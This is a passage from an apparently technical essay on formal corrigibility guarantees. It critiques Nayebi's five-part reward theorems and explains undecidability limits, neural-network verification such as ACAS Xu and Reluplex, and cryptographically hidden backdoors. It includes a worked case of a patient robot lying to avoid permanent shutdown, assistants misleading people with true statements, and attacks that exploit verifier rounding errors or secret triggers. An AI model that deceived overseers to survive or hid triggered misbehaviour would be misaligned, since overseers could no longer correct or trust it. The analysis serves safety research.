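where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest possible reward in a round. Because α₄ is smaller than α₁, α₂ and α₃, B_max is more than 4α₄. The margin for side effects, Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅, is less than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if

α₄ > 8α₄ · γ / (1 − γ)

which means that γ is below 1/9. Adding the requirement on Δ₁ lowers the limit to 1/11. The example weights need γ below 1/45. If the smallest side effect that the measure can register is 0.1 instead of 1, the limit is at most 1/81.

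Nayebi states in the appendix that the margins are feasible for γ up to 1/3 when c = 1, because the designer can raise α₄. But α₄ has to stay below three other weights, so raising it far enough means raising them too, which also raises B_max. For larger γ, Nayebi recommends reward clipping, which caps the reward in each round. Even with clipping, the proof fails for any γ of 1/2 or more, which includes ordinary discount factors. If rewards lie between −M and M, a swap gains at most 2M in its own round, while the possible later loss is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M when γ ≥ 1/2.

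An agent with a discount factor γ below 1/9 barely plans ahead. The experiments on side effects used 0.996 by default. The original warehouse robot, which had no safety parts, blocked its button only when γ was above about 0.76, so it already left the button alone in the range that Theorem 3 covers.

A patient robot with this reward can have a real incentive to lie, so the restriction may be more than a weakness of the proof. Suppose the robot has a fault, and the human will switch it off for good unless it denies the fault once. Nayebi sets deference to 0 when the assistant makes none of its three moves, which presumably includes a robot that is off. With the example weights, a stopped robot then earns 40 per round, since it tells no lies, while a running one earns up to 130. In the current round, telling the truth earns 120, and lying earns 50 if the human then approves the action. Lying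 therefore loses 70 now but can gain 90 in every later round. At γ = 0.9 and with no end date, those later gains are worth 810 now, so the robot lies. When γ is below about 0.44, the later gains no longer make up for the loss.

Designers could keep rewarding the robot for deference after it is stopped. The robot would then gain only the task's 10 per round by lying, but at γ = 0.9 that still adds up to 90. A larger weight on truthfulness would deter this particular lie. This suggests that a theorem for patient agents may be possible with weights that grow with the time horizon, but Theorem 3 does not prove such a result.

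### Why small errors grow with the number of rounds

Even for impatient agents, the bound on failure becomes useless quickly unless the assistant is perfect. Theorem 3 multiplies the error by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ... + 1/γ^(T−1)

With γ below 1/9, this factor is more than 400 million after ten rounds. It is this large because the theorem measures planning error from the start, where a mistake in the tenth round counts for less than one part in 387 million. A planner can therefore be almost optimal overall and still lie in the tenth round. If a developer instead required the assistant to plan almost optimally from every round onwards, the bound would grow only in proportion to the number of rounds.

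The printed proof also has a harmless gap. It subtracts the possible later loss in full, then continues as if it had multiplied that loss by the probability that the swap happens. Multiplying is correct, because later rewards change only if the swap happens. With that correction, the bound on failure follows. If there are no errors and the margins hold, the probability of failure is zero.

### Net benefit and loss of control

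For the promise of net benefit, Nayebi defines g as the lowest expected task reward in any history without a failure, and calls the result non-vacuous when g is at least B. B is the highest possible task reward, so this condition holds only if every history without a failure gives the maximum reward. In that case, the formula for the permitted error gives zero.

In the ordinary case the guaranteed gain is negative. With B = 10, g = 5, one round and no errors, Theorem 3 guarantees only that the human loses at most 5 compared with switching the assistant off, because the proof allows switching off to be worth as much as B per round. If switching off is always worth exactly 0, as it is for the warehouse robot, that term disappears and the human gains at least g per round as long as nothing fails. Adding this assumption therefore seems to repair the flaw.

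The promise about control uses a meter L between 0 and 1, where 1 means that people have lost control completely. Each action pushes the meter up by an amount the designer sets for its risk, plus some random noise. Theorem 3 states that, if no failure occurs, the probability that L ever passes a level λ in T rounds is at most

exp(−λ² / 2T)

After 100 rounds, the bound is about 0.995 with λ = 1 and 0.999 with λ = 0.5. Since λ is at most 1 and T is at least 1, the bound is never below about 0.61. It does keep the probability away from 1, as Nayebi writes, but it excludes almost nothing.

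The same assumptions would support a much better bound. The proof relies on the meter never rising on average. If such a quantity also can't be negative, then by a standard inequality its probability of ever reaching λ is at most its starting value divided by λ, however many rounds there are. A meter that starts at 0.1 would have at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 0.5. But in the proof the meter starts at 0. If it can't go below 0 and never rises on average, it must stay at 0 forever, which contradicts the random noise in its definition.

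Assuming that the meter doesn't rise on average also assumes most of what the promise was supposed to establish. Under the theorem's definition, an assistant avoids failure if it asks, tells the truth and has no measured side effects. It could do all of that and still keep pushing the meter up by taking one approved action after another that the designer has marked as slightly risky. Nayebi rules this out by making the assumption part of the definition of corrigibility over many rounds. The meter is not part of the reward, so none of the five parts makes the assistant keep it down.

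### From "implementable" to "formal"

The July 2025 version made stronger practical claims than the revised one. It called the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility and proposed a way to build each part for current language models. For example, the probability that a model assigns to stopping would supply the deference part, and checks against retrieved facts would supply the truthfulness part. It also listed limits. The signals for honesty and impact work at the length of a chat, about 4,000 tokens (fragments of words), but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. Designers would have to widen the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, and the impact part doesn't yet handle the action spaces of robots and code-writing systems.

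The revised abstract no longer uses the word "implementable". Nayebi now writes that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models and offers the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate. According to the slides, whether a given probability of failure is acceptable depends on the deployment.

Whether Nayebi's claim to be first holds depends on how one reads it. Holtman had published a corrigibility layer with proofs years earlier, which Nayebi doesn't cite. Holtman's setting is different, with no off-switch game or truthfulness requirement, and the proofs don't cover some of the 2015 requirements, which Holtman addresses with design advice instead. Hudson, by contrast, writes in an abstract for ICML 2026 that the existing literature specifies no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Hudson isn't replying to Nayebi, and the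 two claims can both be true if Nayebi's assistant is corrigible but not competitive. An assistant that asks before every action and avoids every measurable side effect would struggle to compete with one that doesn't.

### The five claims for a ranked reward

The five parts specify more of corrigibility than the earlier designs do, but an assistant that says nothing still gets the full truthfulness reward, because it has said nothing false. Among true messages, the assistant picks the one whose effect on the human brings the highest task reward. If that reward has a sign error, the assistant will look for true statements that win approval for harmful actions. Nayebi relies on the impact part to block misleading statements that would lead to irreversible outcomes, so the assistant could still mislead the human when the outcome is reversible.

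The revised version also adds an auxiliary measure that can work against correction. It penalises the assistant for changing its own five parts or getting people to change them. If the assistant notices a fault in its reward and reporting it would lead the staff to fix it straight away, the measure penalises the report as a side effect but does not penalise staying silent.

The model leaves out humans who want to refuse a single request and sub-agents that arise unofficially. It also needs a reliable prediction of what would happen if the assistant did nothing. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could make this prediction, which would at least keep the assistant from influencing it.

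Theorem 1 holds wherever a message with no side effects is available, and Theorem 2 holds for worst-case errors. The example weights satisfy all their conditions at once. Theorem 3's bound on failure is correct after a small repair, but only for agents that give almost no weight to the future. Its other two claims need new proofs.

No deployed system is known to meet the limit on worst-case error, and testing on samples can't show that one does. A network trained on the five-part reward might also fail to maximise it at all, as with any other reward.

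Later changes can also break the guarantee. If the warehouse starts to handle parcels worth twice as much, B rises from 10 to 20, and a weight of 30 on side effects no longer meets the third condition. Someone would have to notice and recalculate the weights. An attacker who overwrites the five parts removes the guarantee, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent altered in this way, whether it will ever misbehave.

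## Why no program can check every agent

After an attacker has overwritten an agent's reward, the agent could be any program. No checker can read every possible program and correctly report whether it will ever resist shutdown, for a reason that Alan Turing found in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Running it isn't enough to find out, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day.

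A modern version of Turing's proof starts by supposing that a program H can always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts. H is therefore wrong about what D does when given its own text, so H can't exist. Mathematicians call a question undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case.

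In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. By Rice's theorem, any property of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, and a checker can easily tell whether two programs have identical text or whether one contains the word "shutdown".

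### An agent that waits for another program to finish

Corrigibility is a property of behaviour that some agents have and others lack, so Rice's theorem already suggests that it is undecidable. Nayebi proves this directly, in a result called Proposition 4. It concerns pairs of an agent and an environment, and asks whether the agent has any chance of ever misbehaving, for example by disabling its off switch. The proof has five steps:

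1. Suppose a checker V answers this question correctly for every pair.
2. Take any program P.
3. Write an agent that runs P in the background and otherwise does nothing. If P finishes, the agent disables its off switch.
4. Put the agent in an environment where nothing else happens.
5. Ask V about this pair. "Yes" means that P halts, and "no" means that it runs forever.

V would therefore solve the halting problem, so V can't exist. In a forum post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi calls this a simple reduction that "might be folklore".

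P can be harmless arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, and computer searches have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Suppose the warehouse robot tests even numbers in order while it sorts parcels, and blocks its button if it ever finds an exception. At a billion numbers per second, it would not block the button for at least 63 years. To determine whether it ever would, V would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

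Bad behaviour is easier to confirm than good behaviour. A program can simulate an agent for more and more steps, trying every possible sequence of coin tosses, and it will eventually find any misbehaviour that has a chance of happening. But if the agent is safe, the search runs forever and never confirms that it is safe.

Nayebi also shows, in Corollary 1, that outside help doesn't remove the problem if the agents can use the same help. This covers oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The corollary also ranks how undecidable the set of misbehaving agents is, but the argument in the appendix supports that ranking only for the set of agents that never misbehave. If the ranking were right for ordinary programs, one program could list every safe agent. Another can already list every unsafe one, so a checker could run both and wait for the agent to appear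 on one of the lists, which contradicts Proposition 4. The error doesn't affect the undecidability result.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply the same theory to a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They assume that the agent contains a program able to run anything a general-purpose computer can run, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program, which they consider infeasible in theory and in practice. Their proof, published in a journal in 2021, uses a program that runs another program to its end and then harms people, so predicting the harm requires predicting whether the other program halts.

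The title is stronger than the theorem. The theorem shows that no containment program can work correctly on every possible agent, but a particular superintelligence might have a structure that lets us prove how it will behave. A box that lets nothing out would also contain every program, though it would be useless.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building alignment into the design instead. Developers would assemble each system from a finite set of operations with proven properties and require it to halt after finitely many steps.

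Requiring each task to halt isn't enough to make corrigibility decidable. Suppose that on shift n the warehouse robot runs P for n steps and blocks the button if P has finished by then. Every shift ends on time, but whether the robot ever blocks the button is still undecidable. A fixed limit on the robot's whole working life would make the question decidable, because only finitely many things could happen in that time. Building an agent from proven parts works only if the proven property still holds when the parts are combined. For example, lifting a pallet and driving forwards may each be harmless, but doing both can block the button.

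### What the theorem leaves possible

Proposition 4 rules out a single program that gives a correct yes or no for every agent, in every environment, over unlimited time. Some individual agents can still be checked. The simple check of the warehouse robot's three-row policy, for example, holds for as long as the robot runs. Nayebi's paper concludes in one place that no oversight protocol of finite power can certify safety over an unlimited horizon, but that is true only of a protocol that has to judge every agent.

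A checker may also return "don't know". A sound verifier never certifies a property that doesn't hold, but it may reject safe agents. It can also require the designer to supply a proof. Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but checking each line of a finished one is mechanical and always ends.

Software engineers have done this for large programs. CompCert is a compiler, which translates code people write into code a machine runs. Its developers proved that the translated program behaves as the original allows, for every program the compiler accepts. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls access to memory and hardware. The 2009 proof that its code meets its specification covers about 8,700 lines of C and is about 200,000 lines long. The proof assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

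Both teams wrote their programs with the proof in mind, so the halting problem was no obstacle. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a forum post, sketches a similar plan for cars. The plan starts from a provably safe kernel and adds a proof that, given correct sensor data, the car makes only moves that a formal model of responsible driving allows. The result would still depend on assumptions about how other cars behave.

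AI systems can now write some of these proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given in November 2025, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean for generating code together with a proof of its correctness. A failed attempt produces no certificate, so a low success rate means more work for the developer but doesn't weaken the guarantee. However, these proofs cover the code that the AI system writes, not the AI system itself.

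Nayebi lists restricting the class of agents as one way around undecidability, but considers it unlikely in practice because developers rarely limit what their agents can compute. Strictly speaking, every physical computer is already limited. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has finitely many possible states, so a checker could in principle follow it until a state repeats. The number of states has about 2.4 billion digits, so the check would never finish in practice. For real machines, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, and it remains even when the checker looks only a short way ahead.

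### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

In Proposition 5, Nayebi limits the check to a fixed horizon of H steps and calls an agent safe if its probability of misbehaving within that horizon is exactly zero. The proposition states that a randomised program can decide whether any agent is safe in this sense, and that, for given privacy settings, the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the agent's and environment's description.

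A simple agent casts doubt on this. A logical formula such as "(a or not b) and (b or c)" is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its letters makes it true. The warehouse robot could be given a formula and toss a coin to set each letter to true or false. It blocks its button if the results satisfy the formula and sorts parcels otherwise. Four of the eight possible results satisfy the formula above, so a robot with that formula blocks the button half the time.

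The robot's probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no choice of values satisfies its formula. A checker that decides safety would therefore decide whether any given formula is satisfiable. Tossing the coins and evaluating the formula takes little time, so the robot's run fits well within the horizon that Proposition 5 allows. If the proposition were true, a fast randomised program would solve the satisfiability problem, along with thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and code-breaking. Nobody has proved that no such program exists, but most computer scientists believe it, so Proposition 5 as stated is very probably false.

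The proof in the appendix to Nayebi's July 2025 version shows where the claim goes wrong. The checker runs the agent many times and records whether it misbehaved in each run. It adds random noise to each record to protect private data, averages the noisy records, and outputs "SAFE" if the average is below 1/4.

With enough runs, this procedure approves an agent that blocks its button one time in five. The appendix also guarantees only that the average is within 1/2 of the true probability. With an error that large, the checker could reject an agent that never misbehaves or approve one that misbehaves 70% of the time. More runs would reduce the error, but no number of runs can distinguish a probability of zero from every probability above it.

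The proposition would be easier to defend if it assumed that any agent that can misbehave does so with at least some minimum probability, but Nayebi makes no such assumption. With a minimum of one in a thousand and no noise, about 3,000 runs would be enough for 95% confidence, as with the planted cases that test a human overseer. With the noise, the checker needs far more runs, because a single recorded failure no longer proves that the agent misbehaved. Even at the weakest privacy setting Proposition 5 allows, it would need about 22 million runs to keep the rates of false alarms and missed failures at 5% each.

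For the robot with the formula, the minimum depends on the number of letters. If the formula has 50 letters and only one choice of values satisfies it, the robot misbehaves about once in 1.1 quadrillion runs. A million test runs would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catching it. An attacker could build in the same behaviour by making the agent misbehave only when given a secret 50-bit code. Testers could run the agent for years without entering the code, but the attacker could trigger the misbehaviour by entering it once.

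This difficulty concerns the hardest formulas. Modern solvers often settle formulas with millions of variables when those formulas come from engineering problems. So a developer may be able to prove that one particular agent has zero probability of misbehaving within H steps, even though no efficient method is likely to work for all agents.

### Checking an agent without seeing it

Nayebi also claims that a finite-horizon check can be done without revealing anything beyond "safe" or "unsafe", so a developer could keep the model's weights secret. The claim relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a protocol that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But in the appendix's protocol, the developer sends no messages and the verifier runs the test itself. The verifier therefore needs a way to run the agent, and the protocol doesn't include one that keeps the weights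 secret.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first produces a formal certificate that a piece of software meets a specification of its behaviour over time, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince others of this without revealing the software. The zero-knowledge proof works for a system that already has a certificate, so it doesn't depend on sampling.

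### Repeating a short check

Nayebi recommends checking a short horizon repeatedly. If the checks are exact, this could give a guarantee with no time limit. Suppose the staff certify the robot for 1,000 steps and check it again after 500. If the new check fails, the robot is still certain to obey the button for the remaining 500 certified steps, so the staff can switch it off in time.

The risk that remains after sampling accumulates over time. If each period carries an independent 0.1% chance of misbehaviour, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 periods is about 63%. The check also has to start from the robot's actual state, including anything stored in its memory.

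### Agents that write other agents

Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many rounds requires every sub-agent, and any sub-agents it starts, to be corrigible at all future times. An agent that had to launch every corrigible program it was offered and refuse all others would need the checker that Proposition 4 rules out. An agent can instead launch only programs that come with a proof of corrigibility, but it will then refuse some harmless programs, and someone has to write the proofs.

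Each proof has to show that the new program obeys the button and that it follows the same rule when it launches others. Otherwise the guarantee would end after one generation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that everything it certifies is true. An agent therefore can't use its own proof system to show that a successor relying on the same system will launch only safe programs. Designers can put the proof checker somewhere that no agent can rewrite, and assume that it is reliable. An agent that could replace the checker would remove the basis for every later proof.

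Checking that a sub-agent has inherited an exact copy of Nayebi's five-part reward is simpler, because it means comparing text, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out. The same comparison works for an agent that rewrites other parts of its program, as long as the reward stays in a separate file and the rest of the program still acts on it. The comparison fails for a trained network, because the goal isn't stored in a separate file and a single training update changes the weights.

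## Verifying a trained network: aircraft collision avoidance

Nobody can read a trained network's goal off its weights, but a verifier can calculate what the weights imply about its behaviour. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that recommends turns when another aircraft comes close. Its designers first modelled encounters as a partially observable Markov decision process and stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes. That could be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verifier on an early prototype of these networks.

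Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's heading ψ relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It selects one of 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

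### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties to check. One is that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards it. As a formula:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR)

Here v_own and v_int are the speeds of the two aircraft, and each y is the score of one advisory. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so a ψ close to π means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. An earlier evaluation of the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

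| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
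| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property did not account for this. The violation in the last row was a real fault, because the network did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

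### Splitting and bounding

Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z). If the sign of z were known for every neuron, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could quickly find any input in the region that violates the property. A verifier can consider each sign separately by splitting, which means treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as two cases. With 300 neurons, that could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

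Bounds on each neuron's z make most of this splitting unnecessary. If z stays positive throughout the region, the neuron doesn't need to be split into cases. The simplest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network.

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. This sum equals |x|, so it never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives a looser range of 0 to 2 because it adds the neurons' separate ranges, each 0 to 1, even though the two neurons can't both be positive at the same time.

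If the specification requires an output of at most 1.5, the bound of 2 neither proves nor disproves it. The verifier can prove it by splitting on the first neuron. When x ≥ 0, the second neuron's value is 0 and the output is x. When x ≤ 0, the first neuron's value is 0 and the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the verifier does not need to split on the second neuron.

Straight lines can give better bounds than intervals. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Adding this bound for both neurons gives (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, the true maximum, without splitting. Today's best verifiers combine these linear bounds with splitting.

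Reluplex instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by allowing a neuron's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input during the search for a violation. It repairs these inconsistencies as it goes and splits only on neurons it has repaired five times. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds often settled all the others. The proof for the approaching intruder took about 1,240 splits per network.

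### A logical formula inside a network

No verifier is likely to be fast on every network, for the same reason that no checker is likely to be fast on the robot that tosses coins to test a formula. A ReLU network can evaluate such formulas. If the letters a and b take the values 0 (false) and 1 (true), the clause "a or not b" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b))

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, and the sum reaches the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Asking whether any input produces that sum is therefore the same as asking whether the formula is satisfiable. Running the network is enough to confirm a violating input once someone has found it. Problems that are easy to confirm in this way, but at least as hard to solve as satisfiability, are NP-complete.

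Katz and colleagues' printed proof of this contains an error. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof adds a condition meant to force each one close to 0 or 1, but it also allows 0.5. If every input is 0.5, each three-literal clause scores 1, so every formula looks satisfiable. Requiring |x − 0.5| = 0.5 for each input x would fix this, and two neurons can compute the absolute value. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the proof and shows that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

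### A correct advisory and a collision

The property about the approaching intruder holds for all 42 networks, but it does little to protect the aircraft. At a distance of 1,800 feet and a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, the aircraft and the intruder meet in under a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which moves the aircraft less than 30 feet to the side before then. If both are at the same altitude, the right advisory comes too late to prevent a collision.

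To find out whether the system prevents collisions, a verifier has to follow the whole loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next inputs. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this under the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft turns immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They started from every near mid-air collision (same altitude, less than 500 feet apart) and worked backwards to see whether it could develop from a starting position outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network.

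Within a minute, the search found collisions that also happened with the original networks and without rounding. In one, the aircraft is already moving out of the way of an intruder behind it when the system turns it back into the intruder's path. Random testing rarely finds such cases. Batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged about 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and only 0.07 when their vertical separation was shrinking.

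Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, but it applies only to the system with rounded inputs. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft can close by up to 2,400 feet between checks, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone without being detected. Bak and Tran say existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

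A shutdown proof faces the same difficulty. A network could respond correctly every time someone presses the button and still steer the robot towards places where nobody can reach it.

### From 300 neurons to transformers

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), compares thirteen tools on standard problems. Three solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The original attempts to verify some of these took days or never finished. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights.

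Size makes this sound closer to current AI systems than it is, because most of the image problems concern local robustness. The verifier starts from one image x and has to prove that

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, then the network gives x′ the same label as x.

One set of problems uses small vision transformers, relatives of the networks behind language models, with two or three layers. Each proof covers tiny variations on a single 32 by 32 image, in which each colour value may change by at most one step out of 255. That amounts to more than 10^1,465 images, out of more than 10^7,398 possible ones. The ACAS Xu properties are broader because they cover whole types of encounter.

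α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 transformer problems, and a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. ACT may really be better at them, but the competition can't confirm it. The rules accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the people who set these problems had removed the images for which they could find one. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200.

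*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends verification to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The method checks whether the model's next token stays the same when the numbers representing its input shift slightly. For shifts of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of the samples. With a smaller safety margin, it had certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong. With the larger margin, 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no errors. That is encouraging, but choosing a margin by testing doesn't guarantee that the verifier is sound. A shift of 0.002 is also probably too small to turn one word into another.

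Understanding how a network works can make proofs about it shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof would run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. If researchers know that the network attends mainly to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can check those two steps separately with far fewer calculations. The proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, the quality of this bound also measures the quality of the explanation, because a faithful explanation gives a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

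Gross and colleagues had difficulty with the parts of the weights that their explanations left out, because the proof has to assume the worst case for each part and these worst cases add up. They suggest replacing some worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, but the result would no longer be a strict guarantee. Even a strict guarantee of 99% accuracy would allow failure on one input in a hundred, and those inputs could include every serious attempt at shutdown.

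### How a certificate can be wrong

Computers store numbers with limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0 instead of 1. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic could therefore prove something about a network that is false of the program that runs it.

Verifiers also make rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Reluplex rounds, monitors the accumulated error and corrects it when it grows too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claims and to construct networks whose design and weights led another verifier to wrong results. A dishonest supplier could use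 a verifier's rounding errors to get a bad network certified, which is more serious than the delayed button press that rounding caused in Holtman's simulator.

Bak and Tran's method avoids much of this problem because it runs the network on every combination of rounded inputs instead of reasoning about its layers. This only works for networks with few inputs, since the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

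In the 2026 competition, tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one incorrect answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave 1 while solving 3,164 problems. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, which is much less dangerous than certifying a property that doesn't hold.

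Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a tool that reports a proof usually supplies nothing to check. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, some problems contain planted counterexamples that are hard to find, so that false claims of proof can be detected. A counterexample very close to the boundary can still be doubtful, because different software may round the network's output differently. The organisers now run every counterexample in one fixed version of the software, so the verdict is repeatable, but another version might give a different one.

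A correct proof can also stop applying when developers quantise a network, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Suppose the right advisory wins by 0.01, and its score includes a weight of 0.304 multiplied by 5. Rounding the weight to 0.30 changes the score by 0.02, which can make another advisory win. Developers can run the verifier again on the quantised network, or prove the property for all weights within a certain distance of the originals. The second option is harder, but one proof would then cover many small changes.

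Deliberate backdoors are harder to deal with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any network using a digital signature scheme, the technique that proves who sent a message. The network behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature, and an auditor who can only query the network cannot feasibly find such an input. For some training methods that rely on random features, the paper also constructs a backdoor that stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions.

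This limits which networks a sound verifier can certify, though such a verifier still never certifies a bad one. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could prove, for most clean networks from such a training method, that no input triggers the forbidden behaviour. It would never certify a backdoored network, so its answers would reveal which networks had backdoors, and the theorem rules that out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the clean networks too.

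The hidden backdoor works by tampering with the random numbers used in training, so an auditor could block this particular attack by supplying those numbers and repeating the training. Another option is to remove backdoors without first detecting them, which Goldwasser and co-authors studied in 2025 in work cited by *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026).

### Describing a request to stop

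Five physical quantities are enough to describe a dangerous encounter between aircraft. A proof of corrigibility would need an equally exact description of every input that counts as a request to stop, and no such description exists.

The competition includes an attempt at a similar problem, a set called safeNLP in which some inputs are users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot. Its creators generated variants of each question with the same meaning by misspelling it, changing words or having a language model rephrase it. A larger network converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the creators drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then had to determine whether a small classifier gave the right answer for every point in the box. With similar boxes for medical questions, this made 1,080 problems. Two tools solved them all, and the classifier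 passed 418.

A box only roughly captures the sentences that share a meaning. It contains points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 failures may be harmless. It can also miss rephrasings that nobody generated, and a pass doesn't cover the ones outside the box. The proof also takes for granted the larger network's conversion of sentences into points. Requests to stop would be at least as hard to enclose in a box. "That's enough for today" or a hand held up in front of the camera may be a request to stop, while "stop the conveyor" is an order to keep working.

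Resistance is even harder to describe, because the same output can be resistance in one situation and ordinary work in another. Copying files to a second server may be a backup or an escape. Resistance can also develop over many steps that each look harmless, as the collisions did. A formula for resistance would have to cover the network's output, its surroundings, and what people can still do.

One part of the problem does have an exact specification. Suppose the warehouse robot's network receives a camera image and a number s, which is 1 when someone has pressed the button. The specification is that the output is "stop" whenever s = 1, whatever the image shows, and current tools could probably prove this for a small network. But an engineer could get the same result without verifying the network, by wiring the button to the motor's power supply. The robot must also leave the button within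 reach, and proving that it does still requires the missing definition of which camera images show a reachable button.

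## Verifying a gatekeeper instead of the learned agent

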